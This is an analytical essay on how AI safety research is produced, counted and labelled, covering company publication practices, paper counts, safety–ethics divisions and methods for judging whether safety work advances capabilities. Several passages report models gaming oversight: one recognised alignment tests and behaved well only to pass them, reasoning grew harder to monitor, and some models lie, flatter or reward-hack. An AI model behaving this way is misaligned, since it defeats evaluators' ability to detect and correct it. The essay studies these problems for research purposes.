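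Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a concern with existential risk, which directs attention to what a model might do by itself and away from how people use it. The counts fit both explanations and cannot distinguish between them. The study has important gaps because it excludes system cards, the long documents in which companies report tests of a new model, and misses papers that use different words for the same risk. It probably undercounts Meta because the researchers did not search the company's website.

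Companies have done more research on users since then. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page describes a team that studies how Claude affects people's wellbeing, reasoning and relationships. In March 2026 the team published a study of what nearly 81,000 users wanted and feared from AI, and the company has released a dataset to help outsiders study how people use Claude. According to the same page, the findings feed into product improvements, so companies probably find this kind of user research easiest to support.

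### Who decides what gets published?

A university researcher can usually post a preprint whenever the co-authors agree. In a company, managers typically have to approve it, and legal, security or communications staff may ask for changes. Carlsmith showed even a personal blog post about changing jobs, in draft, to communications staff at both the old and new employers. A company may hold a paper back because it would reveal a training method, help attackers get past a safeguard or create a legal risk. Writing a paper also takes time researchers could spend on the next model.

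Google DeepMind, which built its reputation on open publication, is the best-known case of a company tightening its rules. Citing current and former researchers at the company, Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the *Financial Times* in April 2025 that it had begun to delay "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing.

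The publication counts are consistent with that report but do not prove it. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, but output also fell at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, and the universities had no similar reason for secrecy. Google DeepMind was also taking on responsibility for Gemini, Google's main AI product, which would have left its staff less time for papers.

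Its safety researchers have still published a lot since the rules changed. Shah and Farquhar list about twenty papers, reports and tools from roughly two years of work, including studies of how training affects Gemini's safety. But they say that most of the team's work on safeguards is unpublished. So are its recent experiments on debate, a form of scalable oversight in which AI systems argue in front of a judge, though these may still be published. There are good security reasons to keep some of the safeguards work private, but Shah and Farquhar don't explain why most of it is unpublished, and outsiders can't tell whether those reasons apply to all of it.

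### Secrecy and outside checking

When a company keeps its evidence private, an outside evaluator can sometimes examine it for the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an unusually thorough attempt. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and the company gave it extensive access to internal data.

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR could say that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR could also share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of the redactions were hard to describe without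 revealing the confidential information.

The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. Other experts might interpret the data differently, but they can't see it, so readers have to rely on METR's summary.

Private access revealed information that the public would otherwise have missed. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from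 one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

An earlier review had run into similar problems. METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report also depended substantially on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see.

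Outsiders can't easily assess Anthropic's reason for the redactions. A company that sincerely feared a race to build dangerous AI would want to hide methods that speed up research, but so would a company that only wanted to stay ahead of its competitors. In September 2026 Anthropic offered a partial remedy in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. The company also plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. More than one group could then interpret the private evidence, though readers would still have to trust them.

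### Research with a quick payoff

Companies also choose research partly by how soon it will be useful. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to fully explain how neural networks work by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team's priorities had moved substantially over the previous year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

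One reason is that an easier way of checking models may be getting less effective. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read this text for signs of trouble. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, companies will soon need tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

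Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on practical problems and measure progress by experiment. The team had previously concentrated on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many simpler features that people can try to label. It got mostly negative results when it applied them to practical tasks. The change was partly a response to this evidence that the old approach was not working, so the demand for quick results does not fully explain it.

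Practical interpretability has had at least one clear success. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour fell to 0%. Nanda and colleagues explain that the model had become much better at noticing tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Subtracting the pattern only partly fixed the problem, so the true rate could be different, but the company would have badly misjudged the model without doing so.

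The change at Google DeepMind goes beyond interpretability. Shah and Farquhar write that their team used to favour alignment methods that might work even for superintelligent AI, and avoided Gemini's immediate problems because it considered them a poor guide to future risks. The team now works closely with the Gemini developers and tries to get its methods into the product. Shah and Farquhar expect current models to resemble the ones that will substantially speed up AI research, so they think methods that work now have a good chance of working on those models too. They also want to be prepared in case those models arrive very soon.

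OpenAI is a less clear case. In 2023 it set up its Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI much more intelligent than people, and it dissolved the team the next year. Arb Research's 2025 review of the field lists many safety teams at OpenAI but no named successor to Superalignment. The company is still interested in interpretability, however. In November 2026 The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had been discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, an interpretability startup.

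The case for research that produces quick results is strong if dangerous systems are only a year or two away, because research that takes ten years would arrive too late. Researchers who work on real products also find out sooner when an idea has failed. The main danger is that the large company teams have made the same choice. If current models turn out to be a poor guide to later ones, few people with access to the best models will have been working on anything else. Universities and non-profits could take over the slower research, but they would have to do much of it on weaker models.

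### Lists for outsiders, and access to models

Companies sometimes publish lists of problems they would like other people to solve. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes open problems that members of its alignment team considered important, including measuring whether a model is aligned, monitoring its internal activity, supervising it with unreliable feedback and making it forget dangerous information. Anthropic says it would like to see progress in many of these areas but lacks the capacity to work on them itself. It offers no support for the research, unlike companies that attach grants or computing credits to their suggestions.

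A list like this is useful to a doctoral student who has no other way of knowing what developers need. Much of the research on it can also be done at a university. A student could, for example, train several copies of an open model to have different personalities and compare how they behave in unusual situations. But the list covers only research that developers would find useful for preventing catastrophes from future systems. It is therefore an incomplete guide to AI safety in general, with little about how chatbots affect the people who use them now.

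Google DeepMind also helps outsiders directly. Shah and Farquhar report that their team advised more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years. Google DeepMind also released Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools for Google's open Gemma 3 models. The tools include sparse autoencoders, even though the team has moved most of its own effort away from them. This help is valuable, but it probably makes outside research more like the company's own.

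Access largely determines what outsiders can study. Anyone can test jailbreaks on a public chatbot, but the leading companies do not release the weights of their best models, so outsiders can't examine how those models work internally. If a company's newest model starts to hide more of its reasoning, researchers elsewhere may learn of it only if the company reports it.

Researchers cannot answer some questions with access to a model alone. Strauss and colleagues list four kinds of information that companies keep largely to themselves: logs of conversations, reports of safety incidents, the data and methods used to adjust models, and the results of internal tests. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot leaves vulnerable users worse off needs conversations over a long period, which outside testing cannot replace. When companies do share such data with academics, they often require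 approval before publication.

Strauss and colleagues propose graded access to company data. Verified academics would get limited samples with privacy protections, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies would need some legal protection in return, since the records could be used against them in court. The researchers argue that this would be cheap because companies already collect the data for their own use. The technical cost may well be low, but companies would be giving their critics better evidence, and few are likely to do that on a large scale unless a law requires it.

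## How much published research is about safety, and which kinds have grown?

Safety research is a small but fast-growing part of machine learning. Dan Hendrycks counted the papers at NeurIPS 2021 by hand and judged about 2% to be related to safety, or roughly 47 of the 2,334 papers in the main track. Hendrycks and Woodside thought the share should be above 30%.

Later counts use language models, which can read far more abstracts than a person can. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Oduro used them to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences, four on machine learning, three on language and three on ethics and society. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, did the same for 55,794 papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

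| Year | Safety papers at ten conferences (Silva and Oduro) | Safety papers at three conferences (LessWrong study) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | | 9 of 2,701 (0.3%) |
| 2020 | 34 of 6,946 (0.5%) | 26 of 3,669 (0.7%) |
| 2021–22 | 126 of 16,935 (0.7%) | 79 of 9,672 (0.8%) |
| 2023 | 160 of 10,736 (1.5%) | 101 of 6,619 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 580 of 14,513 (4.0%) | 370 of 8,905 (4.2%) |
| 2025 | 1,282 of 20,160 (6.4%) | 744 of 12,249 (6.1%) |
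| 2026 | | 999 of 11,979 (8.3%), without NeurIPS |

In Silva and Oduro's count, the number of safety papers rose 38-fold in five years. The conferences nearly tripled in size, so safety's share of papers rose 13-fold.

The two counts agree closely, but they are not independent. Both used DeepSeek models and sorted papers into four classes with nearly identical names, so they probably share some mistakes. Both also leave out preprints, workshop papers, company reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. They are therefore a better guide to how common safety research is in mainstream machine learning than to how much of it exists overall.

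### How the language models sorted the papers

Silva and Oduro had a model sort papers by title and abstract into four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, and general machine learning. They told it to choose safety or ethics in unclear cases, and it put 3,172 papers in the safety class. Another version of the model then reread these with longer instructions and rated how central safety was to each paper. It rejected nearly a third because safety was only a minor topic in them, which left 2,182.

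To look for errors, Silva and Oduro ran a second model, Gemma 4, on samples of the papers. The two models agreed on 98% of papers about whether to keep them at the first stage, and on 85% about whether to confirm them at the second. The 85% is less impressive than it sounds, because both models confirmed most papers and would often have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

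Kappa is 0 if the models agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 if they always agree. It was 0.46 at the second stage, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement. The exact number of safety papers is therefore uncertain. The growth is much more certain, because the share before the second stage rises in the same way and is only 1.5 to 2 percentage points above the share after it in each year.

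One of the two researchers also judged the papers on which the models disagreed, and agreed with the study's original label in 96 of 131 cases. The first stage did worse. It was right on 12 of 30 papers, and all 18 errors were papers it should have dropped, which the second stage is meant to remove. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, and the researcher who judged the disagreements had designed the categories, so may not have been neutral.

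### How the definition changes the count

Researchers have no agreed definition of AI safety. ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks emerging technology, points out in *How we define AI safety tools* that the subject has no authoritative journal and no category of its own in the main paper archives. ETO therefore wrote a very broad definition and trained a model to find matching articles in English-language scholarly literature. *Still a drop in the bucket*, also from ETO, estimates that about 45,000 safety articles appeared between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. That is around 7,500 a year, while the LessWrong study found only 101 at its three conferences in 2023.

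Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition of safety, close to the one frontier companies use in their safety policies. It covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Under their rules, a defence against attacks on a chatbot counts as safety, while a similar defence for an image classifier counts as reliability. If a researcher switched from defending image classifiers to defending chatbots, their work would have started to count as safety even though they were still studying the same problem. Since much of the field moved to language models in these years, some of the 13-fold growth probably came from switches like this.

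The number of papers counted as safety research depends heavily on such rules. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) used a broader definition that includes robustness of all kinds. Silva and Oduro found 1,882 of that study's safety papers in their own collection, but their first-stage model had classified only 27% of them as safety, with 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics.

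*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) would go further and judge all work to prevent or reduce harm from AI on its merits, without arbitrary distinctions. Adding Silva and Oduro's ethics papers to their safety papers roughly shows the effect. The combined share rose from 5.1% in 2020 to 12.4% in 2025. The 2025 figure is about twice the share for safety papers alone, but the combined share grew less than 2.5-fold over the period.

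### Which topics have grown

In both counts, each safety paper falls under one main topic. The table shows the largest topics and some of the smallest. Agent foundations is mathematical theory about how an ideal agent would reason.

| Main topic | Silva and Oduro, 2020–25 | LessWrong study, 2019–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 (35%) | 657 (28%) |
| Red-teaming | 422 (19%) | 286 (12%) |
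| Alignment training | 398 (18%) | 457 (20%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 127 (6%) | 298 (13%) |
| Safeguards | 124 (6%) | 199 (9%) |
| Scalable oversight | 113 (5%) | 164 (7%) |
| Agent foundations | 37 (2%) | 27 (1%) |
| Scheming and deception | 14 (1%) | 34 (1%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 (1%) | 55 (2%) |
| Control | 2 | 9 |
| Biological risk | 1 | 3 |

Silva and Oduro report that interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, though the number of these papers rose from about 19 to about 420 because the total grew so much. Work on attacking, constraining and testing models, including alignment training, rose from 18% to 60%, or from about six papers to about 770. The number of agent foundations papers stayed roughly steady, with six in 2020 and about eight in 2025, but their share fell from 18% to under 1%, which Silva and Oduro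 describe as almost disappearing.

Shares from the early years mean little because the field then consisted of a few dozen papers. The LessWrong study found that adversarial robustness, not interpretability, was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022.

The bottom four rows of the table include some of the dangers people most often cite when arguing for safety research. Together these rows account for 28 of Silva and Oduro's papers (1.3%) and 101 in the LessWrong study (4.3%). The conference counts probably understate this work, much of which appears in company reports and online. A paper that detects deception by examining a model's internals may also have been counted under interpretability. Even so, ten leading conferences published only two papers mainly about control in six years.

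### Methods and evidence

Silva and Oduro also recorded the methods and evidence mentioned in each abstract. Of the safety papers, 94% rely on automated metrics, compared with 69% of the ethics papers. About 38% of safety papers examine a model's internals, compared with 2% of ethics papers, and 21% design attacks, compared with 4%. About 1% of safety papers (24) draw on studies of people, 0.8% (about 17) on evidence from systems in use, and 0.4% (about nine) on audits. Each of these three kinds of evidence is at least six times as common in ethics papers.

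The 94% figure may show only that safety research has become ordinary machine learning, where researchers judge most new methods by benchmark scores. The most useful comparison would have been with general machine-learning papers, but Silva and Oduro did not classify the methods in those papers.

The scarcity of other evidence is more worrying. Very few papers that use automated scores also study users. Strauss and colleagues found a similar gap in company research, which concentrates on testing models before release. Readers can learn which defence gives the lowest score on a list of harmful requests, but seldom whether it prevented any harm.

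### What critics of the safety framing conclude

Silva and Oduro are critics of the field they measured. They draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter to argue that safety researchers treat a privileged group's wellbeing as if it were all of humanity's. They found that 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. Of 254 papers in either field that focus on race, only three describe racial harm in the language of safety.

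They conclude that the difference between a "catastrophe" and a "bias" is who is harmed, not how severe the harm is. They also fear that this narrow view will become the default for evaluating AI in general.

A defender of safety research could argue that the study's design produced some of these results. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the definition puts most work on bias in language models in the ethics class, so they also counted vocabulary and places of publication separately. But they did not count an abstract that mentioned only catastrophic risk as mentioning harm to people. A paper on interpretability methods also has little reason to name any community, since people could use the same methods to look for racial bias or for deception.

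The defender could add that the two fields divide the work. Ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and those focused on race rose from 17 to 69, so ethics research has not shrunk as safety research has grown. Many people who work on red-teaming or alignment training would also say they are preparing for the same catastrophic dangers that the 28 papers address.

These answers address most of the numbers, but Silva and Oduro have a stronger example. Several papers presented as ethics research found that filters for toxic language, and alignment training itself, disadvantage speakers of African American English. A safeguard that works badly for some users is faulty by almost any definition of safety, yet none of the 91 safety papers on evaluating harm and trustworthiness discussed race substantially.

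### The divide between safety and ethics researchers

Roytburg and Miller describe each side's main complaint. Many ethics researchers think speculation about extinction draws money and attention away from people AI is already harming. Some engineers reply that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a model.

To measure the divide between safety and ethics research, Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for safety and ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. They labelled each author as safety, ethics or mixed according to the keywords in that person's papers, and linked authors who had written together. Their main finding is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field.

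That figure appears to cover only authors at the two extremes. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations were within their own field. These percentages combine to give exactly 83.1% if links to mixed authors are left out, and mixed authors were 51% of those with at least two papers. Among the rest, 83.1% is still far above the 50% or so that random pairing would produce. So there are two distinct groups who rarely write together, with a large number of people in between. (The keyword method may exaggerate the middle group, since one word from the other list is enough to make a paper mixed.)

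The evidence on indirect links is weaker. Of safety–ethics pairs, 16.9% are connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics are connected, so ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other. Roytburg and Miller stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the fields. The figure was 53% with random labels, which suggests that most co-authorship in the area depends on a few prolific people.

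*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,770 AI ethics papers with 1,780 AI safety papers. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and present harms, and the safety papers more with anticipated risks from capable systems. Both sets of papers discussed problems with transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend that the two fields begin to cooperate on such shared problems. The ethics papers came from two conferences and most of the safety papers from selected laboratories and individuals, so the contrast partly reflects how the papers were selected.

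Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had earlier argued for a broad view of safety in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). They searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research in November 2023, followed up the references of 11 influential papers, and narrowed 2,783 results to 383. They then sorted these papers into eight groups by the risk each one addresses. The largest group covered noisy or unusual data, and the smallest covered undesirable behaviour by AI systems, including a few papers on existential risk. The number of publications had grown steadily since 2016.

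Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the older tradition of safety engineering in fields such as aviation, and that presenting it as a project about extinction puts off people who could contribute. However, their search method makes the field look broad. They searched for words beginning with "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", which would bring in many papers on noisy data, and they mostly missed the preprints and online forums where people discuss extinction. Their review still shows that a researcher can do safety work without having a view on existential risk.

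### Why the label is worth having

Safety research can be defined in many ways, so researchers have some freedom to decide whether to use the label for their own work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways work can get the label without making a distinctive contribution to the safety of AI systems.

If a known safety team publishes a method that mainly makes models more accurate, readers may count it as safety research because of who wrote it. A company can also present a more capable model as a safer one because that sounds better to regulators and the public. Similarly, when a safety funder invites proposals, an academic who already works on, say, the accuracy of chatbots can describe the project as a way to reduce dangerous errors.

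This can happen without dishonesty, because the researcher may sincerely believe that the work belongs under the new heading. A more accurate chatbot does make fewer dangerous errors, and Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate closely with general capabilities.

ETO found that safety articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. We can't tell from this whether the safety label attracts readers or people tend to apply it to subjects that were already popular.

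Mislabelling would inflate the conference counts, because the models saw only titles and abstracts, where authors explain why their work matters. The grant route probably accounts for little of the growth, though. The LessWrong study searched the safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine papers had such a link, but in 2026 only 150 of 954 did. The search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, far too few to change this result. Most of the new authors seem to come from outside the organised safety field, although some may have ordinary science grants for safety work or hope to win safety funding later.

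### Incentives, urgency or tractability?

Safety research may have grown because safety papers became good for careers, because the problems became urgent, or because researchers could now make progress on them.

The timing is equally consistent with urgency and tractability. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and hundreds of millions of people soon used chatbots that anyone could trick into giving harmful answers. A researcher who responded by starting a new project would typically have published it in late 2023 or 2024, when the share of safety papers rose fastest. Safety research also became more tractable in 2023, when Meta released the weights of its Llama models. University groups could then study the internals of a capable language model or attack it on their own hardware.

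The choice of topics is harder to explain by urgency alone. If researchers had chosen the dangers they thought greatest, we would expect more than a handful of papers on control, biological risk and scheming. People disagree about which dangers are urgent, and a jailbreak of a popular product is a pressing problem for its maker. But the topics that grew most are ones where a small group can test an open model and score the results automatically within months. Theory about agents, which can't be scored this way, hardly grew.

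Incentives and tractability would each produce this pattern. Reviewers and employers reward finished papers, and tractable problems are the ones researchers can finish. A student might choose red-teaming because they can make progress there, whether they care only about reducing harm or only about getting a job. The publication counts are evidence that urgency isn't the whole explanation, but they can't be used to separate the effects of incentives from those of tractability.

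Better data could show how much of the growth in safety research comes from authors describing similar work differently. ICLR makes rejected submissions public, so someone could check whether papers presented as safety research are accepted more often than papers with similar methods and results that are not presented that way. A higher acceptance rate would be direct evidence that the safety label helps papers get accepted. Researchers could also remove the introductions and abstracts from papers written before and after 2023 and have a model classify the experiments alone. If safety's share grew much less by that measure, then authors had mostly changed how they described their work.

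The timing of a rise in publications would also help explain it. A rise after a serious incident would suggest urgency, one after the release of an open model or a new tool would suggest tractability, and one after a large call for proposals would suggest incentives. The best test cases would be problems that researchers already considered urgent but could not measure, such as hidden aims. If papers followed within a year of a good benchmark, without any new funding, measurement had probably been the obstacle. If few researchers used the benchmark until a funder offered money, incentives would be the better explanation.

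## What does it mean for safety research to advance capabilities?

A paper presented as safety research may also make models more capable. Whether this matters depends on how much it helps to develop protective technologies first, which is an older question about new technology.

### From technologies to research papers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that nobody can reliably ban a technology with large commercial potential, because there are too many independent powers and too little surveillance. Governments and researchers can still influence how quickly technologies arrive, and in what order. Bostrom used the term differential technological development for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, for example, this would mean promoting vaccines and antiviral drugs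 while delaying biological weapons. Developments that help attackers and defenders equally are neutral for security.

The implications of this principle for AI are not obvious. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, because people would have to face its dangers eventually and it could help with other threats in the meantime. *Differential Technological Development: Some Early Thinking* describes a simple model, based on survey estimates, in which faster AI progress could easily lower the total risk of human extinction. But the result depends heavily on numbers that are very hard to estimate, and other values for them can reverse it.

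In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) assume that other people will go on making AI more capable. They argue that a safety researcher can add differential safety progress, meaning more safety than ordinary progress would have brought. They don't treat greater capabilities as bad in themselves, because a more intelligent model can avoid more accidents, but it can also do more damage if it has bad aims or a malicious user. Knowledgeable, quick-witted people are not always honest or kind, and the same may be true of models.

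### Three models and a balance

Hendrycks and Mazeika use three models to illustrate the problem. A researcher starts with model A and tries to improve its score on a safety metric. One method produces model B, which is safer than A but no more capable. Another produces model C, which is both safer and more capable than A. B and C may have the same safety score, but C's extra capabilities could raise or lower the overall risk, so B is the clearer improvement.

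Suppose the student who wants language models to state fewer falsehoods finds two methods that work equally well. One stops the model from saying things it has reason to think are false, which produces something like model B. The other teaches the model a lot of science, which may also make it better at designing a weapon, as model C might be.

Work on capabilities also improves safety scores. Pretraining makes models more accurate and more robust. An agent that understands the world better can achieve more and is less likely to cause harm by accident. A higher safety score is therefore weak evidence that safety researchers made progress that would not have happened without them.

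The safety-capabilities balance is how safe a model is relative to how capable it is. A method improves the balance if it raises safety more than the accompanying change in capabilities normally would. Hendrycks and Mazeika also suggest improving "a safety-capabilities ratio", but add "so to speak" and give no formula.

A literal ratio of safety to capabilities would be ambiguous. Suppose model A scores 60 for safety and 40 for capabilities, and model C scores 75 and 55. The ratio is 1.50 for A and 1.36 for C, so C looks worse. But many capability scales, such as Chatbot Arena's, have an arbitrary zero point, so we could add 100 to both capability scores. The ratios would then be 0.43 and 0.48, and C would look better, although neither model has changed. A researcher could also raise the ratio just by making a model less capable.

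We can judge a new method by whether it makes a model safer than we would expect, given the model's capabilities. This is more useful than dividing the gain in safety by the gain in capabilities. That ratio is undefined for model B, which gains nothing in capabilities, and even for model C it depends on how many points on one test are worth a point on the other.

### The two-step test

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that safety researchers take two measurements:

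1. How much does the method improve a safety metric, such as accuracy when someone is attacking the model?
2. How much does it change standard measures of general capabilities?

For the second step, they suggest scores such as accuracy on ImageNet or performance on Atari games. For a language model, tests of reasoning, coding and general knowledge would be more natural. Especially cautious researchers can also check that the method leaves capabilities almost unchanged.

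Suppose that, across many existing models, a model's safety score is typically 20 plus half its capabilities score. The student's starting model scores 60 for capabilities and 50 for safety, which puts it exactly on this trend line. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Model | Capabilities | Safety | Safety predicted by the trend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
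| With extra science training | 70 | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| With honesty training | 60 | 55 | 50 | +5 |
| With both | 70 | 60 | 55 | +5 |
| With a crude filter | 40 | 45 | 40 | +5 |

Extra science training raises the model's safety score by five points, but only moves the model along the existing line relating capabilities to safety scores. Any other method that made the model equally capable would typically have brought the same gain. Honesty training produces the same safety score without changing the model's capabilities, so the model rises above the line.

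A model with both kinds of training improves the balance, but it also has a capabilities externality of ten points. That is acceptable if the goal is only to beat the trend, but not if the goal is to leave capabilities unchanged. The crude filter shows why the first step is necessary, because it damages the model so badly that a safety score of 45 is above the trend, even though the model is less safe than it was at the start.

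Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the same reasoning to real data on anomaly detection, the task of spotting inputs unlike those a model was built to handle so that a person can check them. They measure a detector's performance by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen unusual input a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing scores 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

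Image classifiers with higher ImageNet accuracy also tended to be better at detecting anomalies. But extending the trend to perfect ImageNet accuracy predicts an anomaly-detection AUROC of only about 88%. To do better, researchers would need methods that improve detection at a given ImageNet accuracy, such as Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks and Mazeika helped to develop. It trains a detector on varied examples of unusual data, which greatly improves its detection of kinds of anomaly it wasn't trained on.

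The 88% figure is extrapolated from a particular set of models, so it is only a rough estimate of how much progress the field would have made through accuracy alone. The test also depends on what researchers measure in the second step, because a method could leave ImageNet accuracy unchanged and still make an agent much better at planning.

### Reviewing a paper with an X-Risk Sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, for researchers to fill in about their own safety papers. Seven of its 15 questions need a written answer, and the other eight have a box to tick. A tick usually counts against the paper, although no single answer is meant to be decisive.

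*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) is a good recent test case for this question. Its aim is to find out when a model has lied, flattered a user or cheated on a coding task. Models often give unreliable answers when asked about their own misbehaviour, so the researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to play a second role, called the observer, which answers questions about what the assistant did or would do. They took the answers for the observer's training questions from the assistant's actual behaviour. They also repeatedly trained the assistant to keep its outputs close to the original model's, so that it would keep its abilities.

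The observer had a mean AUROC of 0.907 across five evaluations. Asking the assistant after training it to be honest gave 0.864, and asking the original assistant gave 0.776. The table paraphrases the questions and gives the answers a reviewer might reach.

| Question | Reviewer's answer |
|---|---|
| 1. How could the work reduce existential risk? | By exposing deception that a transcript doesn't show |
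| 2. Which dangers does it affect directly? | Dishonesty and hidden behaviour |
| 3. Which wider factors does it improve? | Monitoring tools, and the number of independent safeguards |
| 4. What is at stake? | An observer might reveal that an agent running a power grid was concealing sabotage |
| 5. Are the results fragile? | Tick: the researchers tested one fairly small model |
| 6. Is it implausible that any system could do the task much better than people? | No tick: the observer can use internal activity that people can't easily read |
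| 7. Does the method depend heavily on human reliability? | No tick: models write the training questions |
| 8. Does it sacrifice capabilities or economic value? | No tick: the assistant reportedly keeps its capabilities |
| 9. How does it improve safety more than capabilities? | Detection improves while the assistant's capabilities stay about the same |
| 10. How could it speed up AI or increase the risk? | Developers might trust the observer too much, or train the assistant in a way that teaches it to evade the observer |
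| 11. Does it advance an ordinary capabilities task? | No tick |
| 12. Does it help research on general goals such as prediction or reasoning? | Debatable |
| 13. In people, is the skill known to depend strongly on general intelligence or education? | No tick |
| 14. Does it improve safety by advancing other capabilities? | No tick |
| 15. Is there anything else to explain? | Training the observer also changed the assistant |

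Question 5 matters most in deciding how far to trust the result. The evaluation for reward hacking (a model cheating to pass a test) had only 40 examples. The researchers also did not test the observer on models that others had deliberately trained to have hidden objectives. Such models would be closer to the danger described in the answer to question 1 than an assistant that flatters its users.

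Question 12 is difficult because it lists so many general goals, including prediction, reasoning, planning, efficiency, helpfulness and following clear instructions. The observer learns to predict and reason, and the average length of its reasoning rose from 600 to 1,700 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) in the second stage of training. A strict reviewer could tick the box for almost any paper that trains a language model, but most reviewers would probably leave it empty here because the observer was learning to reason about one assistant's behaviour.

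The answer to question 9 relies on the capability scores, which need checking here because training one role can affect the other. After the training, simply asking the assistant about its behaviour worked much better, with the AUROC rising from 0.776 to 0.892, and the assistant's ordinary responses had also shifted somewhat. The researchers offer several explanations but can't tell which is right. The change seems good for safety, but a reviewer should not assume that the assistant's capabilities are untouched.

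If the capability scores hold up, this paper is close to the ideal of model B. Ordinary progress probably would not have produced the same gain, because models appear to get harder to monitor as they become more capable.

The sheet relies on researchers to judge their own work. Hendrycks and Mazeika provide five completed examples, including one for Jiminy Cricket, a set of text adventure games they helped create to test whether agents behave morally. To run its experiments faster, the Jiminy Cricket team had changed a popular software library to generate text more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge in the completed sheet that this contributes to general capabilities research, but they leave the box for question 12 empty because other tools already offered similar speed. That judgment is reasonable, but researchers have an obvious interest in making it, so an outside reviewer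 could usefully fill in a second copy.

### Splitting a broad goal

Sometimes a safety goal combines several things, and only some of them are general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika split truthfulness into three parts:

- Accuracy is having beliefs that match the facts.
- Calibration is having the right amount of confidence. If a well-calibrated model is 80% sure of each of 100 answers, about 80 of them will be right.
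- Honesty is saying what one believes.

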